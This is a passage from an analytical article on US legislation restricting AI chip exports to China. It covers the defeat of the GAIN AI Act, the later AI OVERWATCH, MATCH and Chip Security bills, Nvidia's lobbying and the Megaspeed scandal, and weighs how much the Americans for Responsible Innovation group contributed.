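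Its cleverest point was that if there was no shortage, as Nvidia claimed, the company could fill every American order, sign the certification and keep selling to China, so it had little reason to fight the bill. This is a good reply, but it ignores the cost of the notices, the delay and the legal risk, which Nvidia would have faced even if chips were plentiful.

The letter's most striking evidence was Huang's remark to investors that August, "Everything's sold out." According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the sentence began with "The buzz is", which the letter left out. Nvidia later qualified the remark by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals.

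Carson went further than the letter in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, saying that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". Taken literally, that is as much an objection to selling to Germany as to China. The letter told senators that the measure placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. That was also an overstatement, because the September amendment would have required a licence for sales to Malaysia, where most buyers did not yet need one.

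The scarcity argument could win over people who did not accept the security case. The Trump administration had decided that summer that China could have the H20, and a senator who agreed could still think an American startup had a better claim to manufacturing capacity. On Steve Bannon's podcast, Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment", while Warren spoke of small businesses forced to wait behind China's tech giants, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). But ARI's case now relied on an argument that, unlike the security argument against selling chips to China's military, would lapse if Nvidia caught up with its orders.

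### Nvidia's reply and the independent critics

Nvidia said that it already served its American customers and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". It told Tom's Hardware that its worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and expand the market for American businesses. It said the H20 was a separate product, less advanced than the chips Americans were buying, and that selling it had "no impact" on the supply of those chips. It also warned that the bill would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips.

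Nvidia compared the measure to the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which it dismissed as "doomer science fiction". The comparison was partly fair in September, because the amendment also required licences for much of the world while exempting close allies, though it set no caps on sales. The November bill dropped the worldwide requirement. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that a month later Huang still called the GAIN AI Act "even more detrimental" to the United States than the rule, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the narrower bill.

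Independent critics focused on side effects. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that Chinese buyers would offer less for a chip if an American could take over the deal at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers would exploit the public notices. The November bill had largely dealt with the notices by letting sellers keep prices and customers private. Brookings was more convincing when it criticized the term "backlog" as vague. A company that quotes cautious delivery dates could clash with an official who has a stricter idea of what is normal, and a shortage that nobody predicted can look foreseeable afterwards. Facing penalties for misrepresentation, some sellers might have stopped selling to China.

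Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, called the bill protectionism in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, because it would ration chips that the government already allowed China to buy. That charge fits the way ARI and Banks promoted the bill. Howell also expected licensing paperwork to slow deliveries to everyone, and lost revenue to hold back Nvidia's research. He claimed there was no chip shortage, but relied on Nvidia's word and a July 2025 remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that there were "more than enough chips". Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, disagreed. He told Transformer that since 2022 there had been many more willing customers than chips, so any chip for China would have been taken from another customer.

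### When does a sale to China displace an American order?

Suppose Nvidia's packaging supplier can finish 1,000 chips this month and American companies have ordered 1,000 Blackwells. A Chinese company then orders 200 H20s. If each H20 takes a Blackwell's place on the packaging line, the American companies get 800 chips this month and wait for the rest. If the H20s are already in a warehouse, or a line with spare capacity can make them, the American companies get all 1,000 this month, and blocking the Chinese sale would not get them their chips any sooner.

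Selling chips to China affects American buyers less if the chips have already been made. When the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia was left with so many that it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Selling those chips after the government relented would have had little effect on American buyers. The B30A would have needed new production, which can displace chips for American buyers. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out to Transformer that Nvidia makes its Chinese and American chips from the same components in the same factories, so it could build more Blackwells in place of H20s. Chinese orders for the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, might have drawn on both stock and new production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia planned to fill the first of these orders from stock,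 and then that it had approached its manufacturer, TSMC, about making more.

American buyers do not always lose computing power when their orders are displaced, because chips are of no use until there is electricity to run them. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power in recent years, not chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said the next day that power might be the bottleneck, though chips could become the bottleneck later. But Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's largest customers, and a startup further down the queue may have been short of chips when they were not. The technology analyst Paul Triolo has suggested, however, that waits of several months are normal for advanced chips.

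Nvidia was therefore probably right about the H20s it had in stock, and ARI had the stronger argument about newly made chips that needed scarce packaging or memory. The size of the effect on American buyers is unknown. ARI's letter did not identify any American order that a sale to China had delayed.

The administration later adopted a weaker version of what Banks and Warren had proposed. When BIS opened the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. It did not include the public notice or the right of first refusal from their proposal.

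### How the bill lost

Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the measure in his package of amendments to the defence bill. By 26 September 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). They kept it, and on 9 October the Senate passed the defence bill by 77 votes to 20. The House's defence bill had no equivalent, so whether the measure stayed in the final bill depended on negotiations between the chambers.

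Few AI companies took a public position at first. MacKenzie, ARI's spokesman, told Transformer that the companies feared Nvidia, which could "move you to the back of the line". That explanation suited ARI, and MacKenzie gave no example of Nvidia doing this. Anthropic reported lobbying on the bill that autumn, though, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. The bill would have given both companies priority over Chinese rivals. But given what their executives had just said about power, they may have cared more about the exemption for trusted companies, which would have let them ship chips to their own data centres in much of the world without a licence.

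Their support was not enough to pass the measure. On 20 November Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were lobbying Congress against it. On 3 December Huang met Trump in Washington and then Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but opposed a law to guarantee it. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the measure out of the defence bill, which became law later that month.

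Huang's visit probably came too late to decide the matter, since the White House had already opposed the measure for more than two months. Nvidia's longer campaign may have mattered more. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports that the company spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the 2024 figure.

Banks raised the subject again when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, accusing Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat the bill. That is close to Nvidia's total federal lobbying spending for 2025, which also covered energy, quantum computing and workforce development. Lobbying disclosures do not divide spending by bill, but Nvidia almost certainly spent less than $5 million on this one. In his written statement for the hearing, Huang endorsed the principle of the bill he had fought, writing that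 America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first". Banks told CNN afterwards that there were "inconsistencies" in Huang's testimony and a "good chance" that he had lied (Parks, 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*).

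## What has Congress done since, and how much was ARI's doing?

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the chip bills that ARI supports, but three were being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit sales of AI chips to China; and the MATCH Act, which would limit sales of chipmaking machines. ARI endorsed all three, but other groups and the bills' sponsors did most of the recorded work on them, and the Megaspeed scandal probably helped the bills more than ARI did.

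### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025. Lawmakers had dropped the GAIN AI Act two weeks earlier, and that month the administration announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

The House bill divides chips into two tiers, as Khawam (2026) explained in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. For the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence for China or another country of concern, and Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution. Commerce would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's top Blackwell chips. It would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower tier's processing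 thresholds, so that Nvidia could not design another chip to stay under the upper limit. The bill would cancel existing licences for both tiers and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China.

The congressional review is weaker than it sounds because it copies the procedure for arms sales, under which the president can veto a resolution and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, none of which stopped a sale. The review would still force officials to defend each sale in public. The State Department usually holds back an arms sale if a senior committee member objects, and this informal custom is a more effective check than the resolutions. Commerce might not adopt it, so the ban on the most powerful chips is the part of the bill most likely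 to change what China can buy.

Senators Banks and Warren, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April 2026. According to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Commerce would have to certify that a sale to China would not reduce the supply of those chips to American customers. The GAIN AI Act had the same aim but made the seller responsible for the certification. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, adds that Commerce would also have to certify that the buyer would not support a foreign adversary's military or intelligence services. This would be hard to check once the chips were in China.

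The January 2026 rule that opened the H200 to case-by-case review caps exports to China at half of each chip's American sales. Khawam estimates that cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. But Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders, then gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. If China limits its own purchases, an American ban on the H200 would deprive it of far fewer than 900,000 chips.

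David Sacks made the White House's main argument for selling, which was that running Chinese AI on American chips gives Washington leverage and is better than handing the market to Huawei. That assumes that buying Nvidia's chips would make China less determined to replace them. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media in January that it would not, and that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Wei had patriotic reasons to say so, but Beijing's requirement to buy domestic chips supports his claim.

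Other opponents objected to Congress having a say at all. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* (2026) warned of legislative gridlock in an already complex system. When a social media post described the bill as an attack on presidential authority, Sacks replied "Correct." The constitutional objection is weak, because the president's power over exports comes largely from laws that Congress passed. There is a stronger practical objection, since a 30-day wait would apply to every licence, including uncontroversial ones.

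A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for them. The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns, but it did not identify who funded this one. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. On 21 January the committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

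In its letters to appropriators, ARI had originally asked the government to enforce its existing rules. ARI went further by supporting the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop or delay sales that the government has chosen to allow. Its published case for the change is one sentence in its July statement, where Rocco wrote that chips sold to China can speed up the country's military modernisation.

### The MATCH Act

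The MATCH Act deals with Chinese chipmaking, which critics say the controls encourage. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short wavelengths of light, and existing controls keep these machines out of China. Chinese firms can still get the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, mainly because allied governments restrict them less than Washington does. These older machines can produce capable but less efficient chips for Huawei.

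Members of both parties introduced the bill in early April 2026. The Office of Representative Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* lists its main provisions. It would ban sales of "chokepoint" equipment, including DUV immersion machines, to anywhere in China. It would also tighten restrictions on every factory run by five Chinese companies, among them Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The bill covers servicing as well as sales, which matters because China already owns many of these machines and they need regular maintenance.

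American law alone cannot easily achieve this, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines. The bill would therefore give allies 150 days to match the American restrictions. After that, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), BIS would have to claim jurisdiction over allied tools built with American technology. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), a sponsor, described a looser test, in which allies would have to "demonstrate progress" by the deadline. The difference matters because an ally could show progress in 150 days by starting to draft a regulation, but would be unlikely to have one in force.

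The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, the narrowest margin of the three. Lawmakers softened the bill either before the vote or soon after it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that they had removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool.

ARI endorsed the bill and celebrated the vote the same day. It argues, as Rocco later put it, that a Chinese chip industry could "negate the national security benefits" of the chip controls. This at least addresses a problem that ARI's letters to appropriators left out: the controls may give China more reason to make its own chips. Withholding chipmaking machines makes that harder, but it also gives China more reason to build its own machines.

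The bill's cost would fall largely on an ally, the Netherlands. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quoted the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise", and reported that the EU's trade commissioner had serious concerns. The outlet belongs to the Chinese state, which gains from a quarrel between the allies, but EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) also reported Dutch resistance. The Dutch foreign minister had said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. The bill relies on allies giving way under pressure, but the Dutch statements suggest they might contest it.

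### Into the defence bill

On 17 June 2026 a coalition asked congressional leaders to put five measures into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 (FDD Action, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Three were the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The other two were a law against Chinese companies renting American AI chips through the cloud, and penalties for those who copy American models by querying them on a large scale.

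Four weeks later, a news report said that the first three would be in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that party leaders agree to take together. The report, which Banks reprinted on his website as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), called this a big win for China hawks but said that the package would cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, a two-year ban would last until about a month before the end of Trump's term. An 18-month ban would expire in mid-2028, leaving the administration more than six months in which it could license those chips. But the Senate package contains a stronger version of the MATCH Act than the one the House committee approved, according to American Compass.

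The Chinese embassy objected within days. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, said "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest, and told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill containing the package, because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own bill on 22 July, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported. On 27 August, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation asked the House Speaker and majority leader to make sure that the final bill included all three chip measures. Their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*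 (2026), cited reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was trained on banned Blackwell chips, partly inside China. If correct, those reports support better enforcement more than another ban, since selling Blackwells to China was already illegal.

The industry opposed all three bills but fought some harder than others. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September the two chipmakers were pressing the administration to remove the provisions from the defence bill or soften them. Nvidia had beaten the GAIN AI Act with White House support, so this was an obvious approach to try again. Democrats pushed the other way. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Schumer, Warren and Senator Andy Kim pressing Trump on the controls during Xi's visit, and Warren asked Trump to confirm that Huang would have no seat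 at the negotiations.

In mid-November negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. On 3 December lawmakers were still seeking to include the chip measures, and no final version had been passed or signed. The White House is the largest uncertainty. In July it had taken no public position on the three bills, whereas it began lobbying senators to remove the GAIN AI Act soon after that measure reached the equivalent stage. Sacks had criticised the AI OVERWATCH Act on social media, but this did not amount to a veto threat.

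### Megaspeed and the December hearing

Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over its Nvidia chips, is a spin-off from a cloud business owned by the Chinese government. By March 2026 it had imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Huizenga published by Cotton's office. In November the case became a scandal about Nvidia itself, partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. He was briefly out of his post that month, and some articles from the time call him the former chief executive. He was back in the job when he testified on 3 December.

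The personal relationship matters for export controls only if it affected how Nvidia checked its customer, and nobody has shown that it did. The investigation also has not established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. One allegation is that Megaspeed shipped restricted chips into China without a licence, which would be illegal. The other is that it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, which could have been legal before November 2026, when Commerce changed the rules.

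The interim rule that Commerce issued on 16 November addresses both possibilities by requiring licences for countries such as Singapore and limiting chip rentals. The timing suggests that Commerce was responding to the scandal, but smuggling cases in the region go back to early 2025, so it had other reasons to act. Commerce can also withdraw the rule. Writing the rental limits into law, which Nvidia supports, would make them harder to reverse, while leaving the company free to oppose the rest of the package.

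The affair gave members of Congress a reason to press ahead. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described an "eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress. In June, Nvidia (2026) had declined an invitation to a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI, but in December Huang attended a hearing about the company.

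At the hearing, Huang admitted that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia had said for years that it had no evidence of diversion. He endorsed none of the three bills, and he had publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act earlier in the year. Warren accused him of having lied to the public and to investors. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, was nearly as hostile. He said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", and that he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

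The same day, Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This was his most useful act for the bills' supporters, because an objection from his committee could have given negotiators a reason to drop the measures.

### How much did ARI contribute?

There is little record of ARI's work on the 2026 package. It endorsed the three bills, praised the committee vote on the MATCH Act and the Senate package, and kept lobbying Congress. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, was one of 22 people who signed the June letter. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) shows that FDD Action led that effort, and the letter lists affiliations for identification only. American Compass, ARI's partner in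 the 2025 campaign for the GAIN AI Act, signed the August letter to House leaders, but ARI did not.

The Senate package came four weeks after the June letter and took up three of the letter's five requests. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced the package, because Banks and Warren had been pushing the same bills for months and the House committee had already approved all three by large margins. No senator or staff member has publicly credited ARI with a clause or a vote.

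ARI argued at length in 2025 for serving American buyers first, an idea included in both versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act. ARI helped defend the idea, but there is no sign that the idea came from ARI. Banks and Warren filed their amendment a week before ARI and American Compass sent their letter.

Prosecutions have a better-documented connection to what Congress did. In March 2026, shortly after the Justice Department unsealed the Super Micro indictment, Cotton and Huizenga cited it when they asked Commerce to start applying parts of the Chip Security Act without waiting for Congress (the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). The House committee approved the bill unanimously six days later. The bill's sponsors had introduced it ten months before the indictment, so the indictment can't explain why the bill existed, but they plainly thought the indictment would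 help pass it. Megaspeed is a similar example. Scott opened the December hearing by complaining that chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies, and endorsed the measures that day.

ARI's work may still have had an effect. Lobbyists do much of their work in private meetings, and disclosure forms list a group's spending and the issues it raised but not whom it persuaded. ARI had also been asking for more enforcement money and a hearing on Nvidia's knowledge of smuggling long before November 2026, so its proposals were ready when a scandal made them popular. But the same was true of FDD Action and the bills' sponsors. ARI also spends far less on lobbying than Nvidia.

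Some trade press has treated ARI as a lobby for the AI industry. ARI's denial of corporate funding and its known donors make that unlikely, though companies such as Anthropic do stand to gain from export controls because, as Khawam points out, AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use American chips. Other critics suspect that worry about dangerous AI lies behind ARI's arguments about China, a view that fits Nvidia's talk of "doomer science fiction". This suspicion has more support, because ARI's main known funder gave its grant out of concern about advanced AI, while ARI's statements on chips are almost entirely about national security and competition. But a group can hold both worries, and ARI has raised the issue of export controls since its launch.
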